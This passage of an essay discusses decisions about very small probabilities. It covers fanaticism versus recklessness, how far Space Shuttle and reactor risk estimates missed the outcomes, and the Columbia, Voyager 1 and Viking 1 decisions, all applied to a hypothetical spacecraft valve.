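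Faced with a similar choice about losses, a negatively timid person refuses a deal that would make a possible loss much smaller but slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas say this can lead to extreme risk-seeking, which they find even less plausible than timidity about gains.

A limit on how good or bad an outcome can be would avoid recklessness, but it would make choices depend on remote events. If the total value of the world is already close to the limit, saving many lives here adds almost nothing. Wilkinson objects that someone who rejects fanaticism might then need to know what happened in ancient Egypt before deciding how to help people today. He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate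 was 1 in a million.

Recklessness has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory either violates an even more basic principle or implies that some gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes. Under weak further assumptions, the slightest chance of an infinite payoff would also be better than any finite payoff. They do not claim to have found a satisfactory solution.

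### When the loss is bounded and the model is doubtful

These arguments depend on payoffs or losses that can grow without limit. Tarsney (2023) makes this assumption explicit in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, where one of his argument's three principles is that any outcome can be made better or worse. The valve does not raise this problem because its failure can do at most 1,000 units of damage. Limiting the damage from one valve does not imply a limit on how bad the world can be.

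A maximum loss also gives the operators a non-arbitrary cut-off, the repair threshold of 0.001. The threshold applies to the total probability of failure, so dividing the failure into many smaller events does not change the decision. The operators do not need a separate rule for ignoring small probabilities, and adding one could only cause mistakes.

People who design systems that deal with strangers may need stronger protection, because the person making an offer chooses the stakes, whereas nobody chooses the loss in the valve case to influence the operators. *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026) proposes that AI agents have both bounded utilities and a cut-off for very small probabilities, so that nobody can manipulate them by promising enormous rewards.

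Rethink Priorities distinguishes known chances, such as those of a fair roulette wheel, from low probabilities that reflect doubt about how the world works. It argues that ignoring a small probability is easier to defend when there is such doubt, because the evidence may be too coarse to distinguish one in a billion from zero. But it admits that this looks reckless when only one kind of mistake would be disastrous. If ignoring an asteroid could end all life and launching an unnecessary missile would only waste money, people have good reason to act on the higher end of the range of plausible probabilities.

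The valve resembles the asteroid in this respect, except that the upper end of its range is not tiny. Suppose the operators know only that its failure probability is between 0 and 0.005. If they judge each option by its highest expected loss, leaving the valve alone counts as a loss of 5 units, so they repair it. They also repair it if they apply minimax regret to the range instead of to the two possible outcomes. Leaving the valve alone could have an expected loss up to 4 units higher than repairing it, while repairing it could be at most 1 unit worse. But minimax regret no longer always leads them to repair the valve. If the top of the range is below 0.002, they leave it alone, whereas judging by the highest expected loss would still lead them to repair it whenever the top is above 0.001.

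The argument for caution is weaker if the repair could also cause a disaster for reasons that nobody understands well. Rethink Priorities adds several such possibilities to the asteroid example, including that a terrorist who wants the asteroid to hit the Earth steals a missile. When both choices carry comparable dangers, neither is obviously the cautious one, and ignoring all of those dangers is easier to defend. The probe's operators would be in that position if opening the coolant system carried a risk as large and as uncertain as the valve's.

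## Predicted failure rates compared with what happened

Operators must choose a setting, such as ε or a limit on relative entropy, for each cautious rule, and past errors are the best guide to how large it should be. Few engineering programmes have estimated their risks numerically and then run long enough to test the estimates. The Space Shuttle is the best documented of these programmes.

### Estimates for the Space Shuttle

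NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Working engineers had put the probability of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000, according to the physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

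The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 39 per cent if the engineers were right and about 1 in 1.1 million if the managers were right.

The managers did not take their figure from a record of failures. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two boosters, so these figures had to be doubled. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets carried no crews, and wrote that the Shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". According to Boyer's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2018), NASA tried to calculate such risks for the Apollo programme in the 1960s but gave up because the results seemed too high. The managers' figure is therefore an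 example of overconfidence rather than of a careful calculation that went wrong.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) list several calculations made by other people in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* and in a longer version of the paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports another, which NASA commissioned after the Challenger accident. The 2006 and 2009 figures come from *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues.

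| Date | Basis of the estimate | Probability of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The 1982 method with more failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| After Challenger | Study by an outside contractor | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house risk model, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar model | 1 in 234 |
| 2006 | Full model, after Columbia | 1 in 67 |
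| 2009 | Updated full model | 1 in 85 |

The shuttle's actual loss rate was about 1 in 68. The 1983 estimate, made before either accident, was within a factor of two of that, which suggests that failure data were a better guide than judgement. The 1998 estimate, made after Challenger but before Columbia, was less than a third of the actual rate.

Almost 200 people contributed to the full model, which covered each flight from lift-off until the wheels stopped. Hamlin and colleagues give a 90 per cent range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123, and say that the result agrees closely with the flight record, then two losses in 129 flights. But this is a weak test of prediction, because the analysts already knew how the two lost vehicles had failed. They were also estimating the risk of the improved Shuttle, while the flight record covers three decades in which the risk changed.

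### Working backwards from the last flight

NASA later estimated how that risk had changed. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the knowledge from 30 years of flights to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. Boyer compares this kind of analysis to peeling an onion. The analysts start with the final risk model and undo the changes to the design or operations one at a time, from the latest back to the first flight, recalculating the risk after each step. For example, the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40 per cent, so undoing it raises the calculated risk by about two thirds.

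*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that the study put the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for STS-133, the third-last. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) summarises a newspaper account with slightly higher early figures of 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. With either set of figures, the early risk was about ten times the engineers' estimate and thousands of times the managers'.

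Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps, and hardly at all over the first 25 flights. Successful flights did not lead NASA to fix the main causes of risk, so they did not make the Shuttle safer. Some changes made it more dangerous. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, more debris struck the orbiter and the total risk rose by about 80 per cent, according to Benjamin and colleagues.

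The retrospective figures are also calculations, and they could be too high because analysts may give too much weight to failures they know happened. A risk of 1 in 10 on each of the first 25 flights implies 2.5 losses on average. NASA lost one vehicle, but the chance of losing one or none at that risk is about 27 per cent, so the estimate could still be right. Near misses also suggest that the risk was high. *NASA Revisits Space Shuttle Close Calls*, which appeared as NASA prepared to resume flights after Columbia, reported near-catastrophic problems on at least one mission in ten. But nobody knows how many of those problems would have destroyed the vehicle with worse luck.

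### Unknown and underappreciated risks

Benjamin and colleagues use the retrospective study to estimate how much risk a good analysis would have missed at the time. They take the full calculated risk before a given flight, then recalculate it as though neither accident had happened, replacing the early probabilities of a booster failure and a debris strike with the much lower values analysts assigned at the end of the programme. The ratio of the two results measures the missing risk.

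Before the 25th flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have given. If the full risk was 1 in 10, analysts would have calculated about 1 in 50. Before the 87th flight, the full risk was about three times what they would have calculated.

Benjamin and colleagues call the risk missing from predicted failure rates "unknown and underappreciated" risk. The two Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks, because engineers already knew that cold could make the boosters' rubber seals fail and that foam could damage the orbiter. Orr describes an unknown risk, a flight software fault that could have cut off fuel to the control jets if engines failed in quick succession. The fault was present on nearly every flight up to Challenger's last, and programmers found it in March 1986, six weeks after the Challenger accident.

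For older rockets, nobody had made a risk model that could be rerun, so Benjamin and colleagues compared early failure rates with later ones. Among 19 types of rocket, about 28 per cent of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7 per cent of all launches. This fourfold difference combines the discovery of hidden faults with gradual improvements in known ones. For individual rockets, they tried to separate the two:

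| Rocket | Initial risk from all causes ÷ initial known risk | Initial known risk ÷ mature risk |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya/Soyuz | about 10 | about 2.0 |
| Atlas | about 3 | about 1.6 |
| Delta | about 1 | about 1.7 |

Multiplying the two ratios gives the total improvement, which was about twentyfold for Molniya/Soyuz. Soviet engineers developed those rockets under extreme time pressure. Delta had little hidden risk because its designers started from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Five of Thor's first ten launches had failed.

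The division into known and unknown risk is uncertain because no analyst had listed the known risks of these rockets before they flew. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated initial failure rate depends on the method. They used the number of launches it took to reach ten failures, which was 19 for Atlas. They also chose programmes with a history of accidents or near misses, and programmes without such a history would probably give lower ratios.

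### Correcting a new system's calculated risk

From these comparisons, Benjamin and colleagues derive a safety margin for new systems. The margin ratio is the missing risk divided by the known risk, so the corrected probability is

calculated probability × (1 + margin ratio)

The table applies their guidelines, in simplified form, to a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000.

| Circumstances | Margin ratio | Corrected risk |
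|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety comes first | about 1 | 1 in 500 |
| Moderate time pressure, or new technology and significant time pressure but safety comes first | about 2 | 1 in 333 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety | about 4 | 1 in 200 |
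| New technology, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule matters much more than safety | up to 9 | up to 1 in 100 |

A team that must keep the actual risk below 1 in 1,000 and expects a margin ratio of 4 therefore needs a calculated risk of 1 in 5,000. Engineers routinely add such margins to estimates of mass and cost. In the longer version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues note that safety policies for spacecraft, reactors and nuclear weapons have not required margins for calculated risks, which amounts to assuming that the risk missing from the calculation is small.

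For the probe's valve, even the highest margin ratio raises the failure probability only from one in a million to one in 100,000. That is still one-hundredth of the repair threshold, so the operators would leave the valve alone. The model-error formula, with ε = 0.01 and q = 0.5, raised the same one-in-a-million figure to 0.005, or one in 200. The results differ because the margin ratio multiplies the calculated risk, while the model-error formula adds to it.

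Benjamin and colleagues justify multiplying by arguing that work on known risks often reduces unknown ones too. After the loss of Columbia, for instance, astronauts inspected the orbiter in space for foam damage, and these inspections could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. They add that this does not hold when engineers focus narrowly on one known failure. The valve is such a case, because its leak checks do nothing to prevent it from seizing.

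Their ratios also come mostly from whole vehicles with risks of a few per cent, and the error can be much larger for a part whose calculated risk is close to zero. Boyer gives the example of three valves that each fail 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 1 in a billion chance that all three fail. If about 5 per cent of failures have a cause that disables every valve at once, the chance is about 1 in 21,000, or 47,000 times higher.

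The margin is therefore more useful for the probe as a whole. If all its calculated risks add up to 2 per cent and the margin ratio is 4, another 8 per cent comes from causes that nobody has assessed properly. That would be a good reason to keep a repair in reserve, if this were possible on the probe, but the operators could not tell from the margin which part to repair.

### Reactor accidents

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full risk assessment of the modern kind, put the probability of a core melting at a nuclear power plant at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2014, Benjamin and colleagues counted three accidents with core melting (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, there would have been about a 4 per cent chance of three or more such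 accidents.

They think the ratio was higher at first, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. That gives a rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, ten times the prediction. But a count that stops soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate.

The causes of the accidents suggest that the study's main weakness was leaving out some ways accidents can happen. At Three Mile Island, poor control room instruments contributed to the operators' mistakes, a problem the study had not included. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Benjamin and colleagues treat only Fukushima as a known risk, and counting it alone gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. They concede that some people would say the risk at Fukushima was underappreciated too.

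The ratio also depends on how accidents are counted and which reactors are included. Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, so counting cores instead of accidents gives five in 15,000 reactor-years, nearly seven times the predicted rate. The study concerned American reactors, however, which had one such accident in roughly 4,000 reactor-years, five times the predicted rate. A single accident is weak evidence against the prediction, because the chance of at least one was about 18 per cent even if the prediction was right.

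### Errors in physical measurements

Large accidents are rare, but scientists publish thousands of measurements with stated uncertainties, and later measurements show how accurate those uncertainties were. If errors follow a bell curve, a result should miss the true value by more than five standard errors only about once in 1.7 million cases.

In the 1990s, Alexander Shlyakhter compared older measurements of physical quantities with more accurate later values. Large errors were far more common than a bell curve predicts, and their frequency fell roughly exponentially with their size. Under a bell curve, errors larger than five standard errors are about 4,700 times rarer than errors larger than three, but they are only about seven times rarer if the frequency falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each standard error.

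David Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017) examined about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and other fields. Measurements of the same quantity disagreed by five standard errors up to 100,000 times as often as a bell curve predicts, or in as many as about 1 in 17 comparisons. The differences fitted distributions with much heavier tails, some close to the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no finite standard deviation.

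A stated uncertainty can therefore be nearly right for most measurements and still make a very large error seem far less likely than it is. But the factor of 100,000 is the upper end of Bailey's range, which describes laboratory measurements rather than spacecraft parts, so it would be wrong to apply it to the valve.

### Spacecraft that outlived their design lives

Some spacecraft have lasted far longer than planned. NASA designed the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity to work for 90 Martian days after they landed in 2004. Spirit lasted more than six years and Opportunity more than fourteen. NASA planned up to five flights for the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, which made 72. Voyager 1 has outlasted its original five-year mission by more than four decades.

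A design life is not a forecast of when a machine will fail, though. It is a period that engineers want the machine to survive with high probability, so most successful machines should exceed it. Suppose that a rover has a 95 per cent chance of lasting 90 days and fails at a constant rate. Its average life is then

90 / (−ln 0.95) ≈ 1,750 days

or nearly five years. On these assumptions Spirit's six years would be unremarkable. Opportunity's fourteen would have a probability of about 5 per cent, which suggests that its true failure rate was lower than the requirement implied.

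The engineers were too pessimistic about dust. They expected it to gradually cover the rovers' solar panels and cut off their power, but the wind repeatedly cleaned the panels. Leaving something out of a model can therefore make a risk estimate too high, although an estimate that is already close to zero can't be too high by much.

The famous survivors are also a selected group, because people remember Opportunity more readily than Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost on arrival. A fair comparison would include every mission with a stated design life. Even then, long lives would not offset the Shuttle and reactor results, because a rover designed for 90 days may last for years even if its engineers were much too confident about one part.

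### Small counts and reference classes

A set of probabilities is well calibrated if events given a probability of 1 per cent happen about 1 per cent of the time. The Shuttle and reactor records suggest that calculated accident risks tend to be too low, commonly by a factor of about three to ten. This is an average for a few programmes and does not show which individual estimates were wrong.

Even the average is imprecise with so few accidents. Two losses in 135 flights are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any constant risk between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19 per flight. The Challenger accident by itself is strong evidence for the engineers' estimate over the managers', because a loss within 25 flights had a 22 per cent chance at the engineers' risk of 1 in 100 but only a 1 in 4,000 chance at the managers' risk of 1 in 100,000. It does not help distinguish 1 in 100 from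 the retrospective figure of 1 in 10, because the probability of 24 successes followed by a loss is about 0.008 in both cases.

A record without accidents is even less informative, as the 3/n bound implies. Feynman collected four estimates of the risk from the Shuttle's main engines:

| Source of the estimate | Estimated risk | Chance of no such loss in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9 per cent |
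| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 98.7 per cent |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64 per cent |
| Independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26 or 7 per cent |

The main engines did not cause either accident. This is some evidence against the consultant's higher figure, but it hardly distinguishes between the Marshall engineers' estimate and an estimate more than 300 times lower. NASA also improved the engines over the years, so the later flights did not test the engines that Feynman asked about.

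The result also depends on the reference class, the group of past cases that an analyst treats as similar. Feynman and NASA's managers disagreed about whether the Shuttle's reference class should include uncrewed rockets. The question of what to include came up again in March 2026 over Artemis II, a crewed mission around the Moon. Scientific American quoted John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, as saying that new rockets succeed only about half the time, but that his team was in "a much better position than that". Honeycutt may have had good reasons for thinking so, since Artemis II's rocket had flown once before and used technology from the Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues' figures would give a failure rate of 28 per cent if the rocket is compared with other rockets on their first few launches, and 7 per cent if it is compared with them on all their launches.

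A narrower reference class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. The probe's operators could compare their valve with all spacecraft valves, with valves of the same design, or with valves that had passed twenty checks through a single sensor. The last group would be the most relevant, but their valve might be the only one in it.

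## Columbia, Voyager 1 and Viking 1

Failure rates from many missions show how far predictions tend to miss, but not what people knew when they made a particular decision or how long they had to change it. Accounts of individual missions can provide some of this information. In 2003 NASA declined to photograph a damaged wing on the space shuttle Columbia. It repaired a thruster fault on Voyager 1 after leaving it alone for 21 years. In 1982 it lost the Viking 1 lander because of a software update.

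Such decisions depend on estimates of the probability of a failure and of how long the mission will need the part. Either estimate can be wrong even when the other is right.

### Foam strikes before Columbia's last flight

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke off the External Tank, which held the propellant, and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam made a hole in the heat-resistant panels of reinforced carbon-carbon that covered the wing's front edge. During re-entry on February 1, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the structure inside the wing. Columbia broke up, and its crew of seven died.

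Foam and other debris had been hitting Shuttles since the first flight in 1981, after which engineers had to replace more than 300 heat tiles. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the vehicle, so the designers made the heat shield to withstand only tiny impacts. The Board found debris damage on every flight, and foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available pictures. But the Shuttles kept landing safely, and engineers and managers increasingly treated the damage as a maintenance problem. Psychologists have since studied this reaction in experiments on near misses.

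The foam that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, a thick block of foam where the tank joined the orbiter. In October 2002, foam from the same place had hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Before the next flight, NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent probability that foam would not come off this area again. One loss in 61 flights, with two ramps on each tank, is a rate of about 0.8 per cent per ramp, which would explain the figure.

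The Board called this calculation a "sleight-of-hand effort". The safety office had included the right ramp, which had never visibly lost foam, and left out three earlier losses from the left one. It had also assumed that no foam was lost on flights without pictures. The Board counted seven losses, including Columbia's, in 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10 per cent.

The correct figure might not have changed the decision to keep flying, because managers believed that the foam would do no serious harm. They pointed out that it had not dangerously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights. But NASA knew of only four of those flights that had lost a large piece from the ramp, and four safe landings are very weak evidence. The 95 per cent upper limit on the chance that the next such loss would be fatal is 53 per cent, and a uniform prior gives a mean of 1 in 6. Engineers who understood the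 materials might have justified a lower figure, but they could not have done so from this record alone.

In December 1988, debris from a booster's nose cap hit Atlantis and knocked off a tile. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robotic arm. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the commander later told the Board that hot gas might have burned through without the plate. Atlantis landed safely, so a count of safe landings does not distinguish this warning from a flight with no damage.

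### The damage calculation

Engineers reviewing film of Columbia's launch noticed the strike on January 17. They estimated the size and speed of the foam, and the Board later found their estimates remarkably accurate. A Boeing analyst, who had used the program only twice before, then entered them into Crater, an equation for how deeply debris penetrates a tile:

depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

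L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The table compares the range in which engineers had validated the model with the values for Columbia.

| Property of the debris | Validated range | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, cubic inches | up to 3 | 1,200 |
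| Diameter, inches | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density, pounds per cubic foot | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed, feet per second | up to 810 | about 700 |

The piece's speed, density and proportions were within the tested range, but it was about 400 times as large as the largest one tested. In the equation, depth is proportional to diameter for pieces with the same proportions. Nobody had tested whether this holds for pieces that large.

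Crater calculated damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. Damage that deep would have exposed the aluminium skin to the heat of re-entry. The engineers did not accept this result, arguing that Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not account for the tile's denser, stronger lower layer. But engineers had observed the overestimates only with small pieces, so they did not know whether Crater would also overestimate the damage from a large one.

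For the RCC panels, the team used a similar equation based on tests with ice. It implied that debris would penetrate a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam would not penetrate even at that angle, because it is less dense than ice. They did no further analysis of the RCC and concentrated on the tiles.

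Columbia's engineers used their own judgement to reject alarming calculations, whereas the probe's operators trusted a reassuring one. The Board reports no calculated probability that the wing would burn through, so this is not a case of someone calculating a near-zero probability and relying on it. The two cases are similar because in both, people treated evidence from one set of conditions as though it applied to another.

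### Three requests for images

The engineers knew that their analysis was uncertain and wanted military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing. The head of the group that reviewed launch film asked for images on January 17. On January 21, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance made a second request, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team studying the strike, made a third by e-mail.

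Two NASA managers contacted the Defense Department about the images, but NASA cancelled the request on January 22, within 90 minutes of making it. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, had asked several managers, but not the engineers analysing the strike, whether they had a "requirement" for the images. The managers said no.

A contractor manager told those engineers that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". To prove the need, the engineers had to know how bad the damage was, but they needed the images to find that out. The probe's operators are in a similar position when they use the posterior they doubt to decide whether an inspection is worthwhile.

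Ham worried that the crew would have to interrupt experiments to turn the orbiter for the pictures. Managers also thought the pictures would not be sharp enough, although nobody in charge of the flight had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph. Ham had told a meeting on January 21 that "there is not much we can do about it". If that was true, the pictures had no option value, however likely the damage was.

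If it was false, even a small chance of damage justified the request. Suppose the chance of fatal damage was 1 in 100, and a rescue would work half the time if images revealed the damage. Taking the pictures would then raise the crew's chance of survival by half a percentage point, saving 0.035 lives on average, and would briefly interrupt the experiments.

The engineers did not know that Columbia was doomed. On January 24 they reported that their analysis, though uncertain, did not show a danger to the flight. Three days later Rocha and several colleagues told a manager that they agreed, although most of the engineers still wanted images. It was reasonable to think damage was unlikely and still want to check.

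### Repair and rescue

After the accident, several NASA officials told the Board that nothing could have saved the crew. The Board asked NASA to find out whether this was true. NASA's *STS-107 In-Flight Options Assessment* (2003) considered repairing the wing in orbit and sending Atlantis to fetch the crew.

The time available depended on the supply of lithium hydroxide, which removes carbon dioxide from the cabin air. If the crew rested and slept 12 hours a day, their 69 canisters would last 30 days, until the morning of February 15. The table compares the study's timeline with what happened.

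| Date in 2003 | What happened | What the study assumed |
|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Engineers see the strike and make the first request for images | NASA learns of the strike |
| January 18 | Boeing engineers begin the damage analysis | NASA requests images, which prove inconclusive |
| January 19 | Rocha asks whether the crew will inspect the wing and gets no answer | NASA plans a spacewalk |
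| January 20 | Engineers agree that they need images | Astronauts find the damage, and work on Atlantis speeds up |
| January 22 | NASA cancels the request for images | Work on Atlantis continues day and night |
| February 1 | Columbia breaks up | The crew waits in orbit |
| February 10 to 12 | | Atlantis launches |
| February 15 | | Columbia's lithium hydroxide runs out |

The repair looked unlikely to work. Astronauts would have put metal tools and bags of water through the hole in the wing, let the water freeze, and covered the hole with insulation. The ice and metal might have protected the wing during re-entry long enough for the crew to bail out at about 34,000 feet, but NASA could not calculate whether they would.

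The rescue was more promising. Atlantis, due to launch on March 1, would have flown with a crew of four. Its pilots would have kept the two Shuttles close together for eight or nine hours while spacewalkers transferred Columbia's crew. The Board judged this "challenging but feasible".

The study's assumptions were generous, partly because the Board had dictated them. It assumed that the damage was visible and clearly fatal, and that NASA would decide quickly and accept launching Atlantis with the same kind of foam that had damaged Columbia. Engineers would have skipped practice countdowns, a leak test and the usual readiness review, and the spacewalkers would have trained for two weeks instead of 40 to 50. NASA called the analysis "best-case" and the timing of the decisions "highly optimistic".

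NASA rated most of the tasks as low or moderate risk but warned that the combined risk was higher. If each of the nine tasks it listed had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready in time, the chance that all nine would be ready would be 39 per cent.

Once the damage was certain, even a small chance of success could have justified a rescue attempt. If the flight had a 1 in 10 risk of killing the four rescuers, the expected loss would have been 0.4 lives. A chance above about 6 per cent of saving the seven people on Columbia would have outweighed that, leaving aside the possible loss of Atlantis.

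The Board concluded that for the rescue to work, managers would have had to be certain of the damage before January 22, the day they cancelled the request for images. Images taken after that would probably have come too late for this plan, but a prompt response to the first request, made on January 17, might have left enough time. The decision not to look therefore became harder to reverse long before re-entry made it final.

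Managers and engineers underestimated the chance of fatal damage to Columbia's heat shield, and managers accepted without investigation that they could do nothing about such damage. Nobody misjudged how long Columbia would need the shield, which had to survive one re-entry on a known date.

### Voyager 1's roll thrusters

Voyager 1, launched in 1977, uses small thrusters to control its roll and keep a guide star in view, which helps it point its antenna at Earth. In 2004, its primary roll thrusters stopped working after two internal heaters lost power. According to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025), engineers decided the heaters probably couldn't be fixed and relied on the backup thrusters alone.

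Kareem Badaruddin, the mission manager in 2025, thinks the team accepted the loss because the backup worked perfectly well. He also thinks they probably did not expect the spacecraft to keep going for another 20 years. This is a later guess about his colleagues' reasoning, not a record of what they calculated.

An engineer can estimate a yearly failure rate correctly and still underestimate the total risk by expecting the mission to be shorter than it turns out to be. If the backup had a constant 1 per cent chance of failing each year, its chance of failing would be 4.9 per cent within five years and 19 per cent within 21 years. The difference is larger for thrusters that gradually clog, because their yearly risk rises.

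By 2004, Voyager 1 had been flying for 27 years. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a system about which nothing else is known gives it a 27/47, or 57 per cent, chance of surviving another 20 years. The engineers knew much more, including that the power supply was steadily declining, so a shorter estimate was reasonable, but another 20 years was still a realistic possibility.

By 2025 residue was building up in the backup thrusters' fuel tubes, and JPL warned that the thrusters could stop working as early as that autumn. The team therefore re-examined the old fault. One engineer suggested that a disturbance in the circuits might have moved a switch to the wrong position. If so, the heaters were intact and the team might be able to turn them back on.

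The attempt was dangerous because engineers had to switch on the dormant thrusters before restoring power to the heaters. If the spacecraft drifted too far from its guide star while the heaters were still off, the thrusters would fire automatically and could cause a small explosion. The engineers also had a deadline, because the only antenna powerful enough to send commands to Voyager 1 would close for upgrades on May 4, 2025, and would work only briefly before February 2026.

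The team made the attempt on March 20. Radio signals took more than 23 hours to reach Earth, so the engineers could not intervene if something went wrong. Within 20 minutes of the first results, they saw the heaters warming up.

Todd Barber, the mission's propulsion lead, told JPL it had been "a legitimate conclusion" that the thrusters were dead. He may be right, even though the conclusion was false. The engineers in 2004 had a plausible explanation for the fault and a working backup, and an attempted repair could have damaged the spacecraft.

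For example, suppose that an attempted repair had a 5 per cent chance of ending the mission and a 50 per cent chance of restoring the thrusters. The attempt would be worthwhile only if the backup had more than about a 10 per cent chance of failing while the spacecraft still needed it. The engineers should therefore leave the fault alone if that chance was 5 per cent, but try the repair if it was 50 per cent. The same attempt could have been a mistake in 2004 and the right choice in 2025.

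The engineers seem to have underestimated both the chance that the heaters could be repaired and how long the mission would last. These errors were probably connected, because a team with a good backup and a short expected mission has little reason to look for other explanations. The engineers were able to recover because the decision was reversible. The thrusters were still on board, Voyager 1 could still receive commands, and the backup lasted long enough for someone to think of the switch.

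### Voyager 1 in late 2026

Voyager 1 has had more trouble since the repair. It loses about 4 watts of power a year, and JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) describes how engineers switched from three devices to lower-power alternatives in September 2026. Without the change, they might have had to turn off another science instrument by the summer of 2027.

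On October 18 and 19, the spacecraft's signal disappeared. It returned on October 20, before engineers sent any commands to fix the problem. They found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had taken over automatically, but they were still investigating why. JPL did not identify the thrusters, so it is unclear whether the 2025 repair helped.

On November 14 the team learned that Voyager 1 had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). Foust reports that the spacecraft was still transmitting a strong carrier signal, a radio signal with no data in it, and that the project manager was confident of a recovery. In *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, Tangermann (2026) reports that NASA was still diagnosing the fault on November 27. After a similar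 fault in November 2023, engineers took until June 2024 to restore normal science operations.

The head of NASA's heliophysics division told Foust that power was one of his last worries about how long the spacecraft would survive. He was more concerned that a diaphragm breaking up in a fuel tank could block the thrusters. To decide whether to risk another repair, the team will again have to estimate how long Voyager 1 would last without one, and they could now overestimate this because the spacecraft is so old.

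### Viking 1's battery update

The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had allowed for software updates by radio, so engineers on Earth could try to help the battery. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about projects that allow only one try, including the development of artificial superintelligence, describes what happened next.

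In November 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander an update meant to let its battery discharge to a minimum voltage, instead of running for a fixed time after each charge. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but never regained contact.

For Viking 1, the attempted repair was the irreversible mistake. A battery that loses capacity slowly gives engineers time to try several remedies, but they need a radio link to send them. An error that breaks the link also leaves engineers unable to fix any other fault, so it is much worse than losing one function. The threshold for attempting a repair has to account for this risk, as it does for the risk of destroying the probe's valve during a repair.

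The update may still have been a reasonable gamble. Suppose the lander would have lasted one more year without the update and two with a successful update. Then the update would increase its expected life as long as the chance of losing contact immediately was below one half. But a large benefit would not justify taking an avoidable risk. If the engineers could have found the error by running the update on a copy of the lander's software, or could have protected the antenna data from being overwritten, they should have done so.

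The essay gives no risk estimate from the time, so it is hard to say how far the engineers underestimated the danger. They clearly did not expect the update to affect the antenna. There is no sign that they misjudged how long they would need the lander, since the update was meant to extend its life.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

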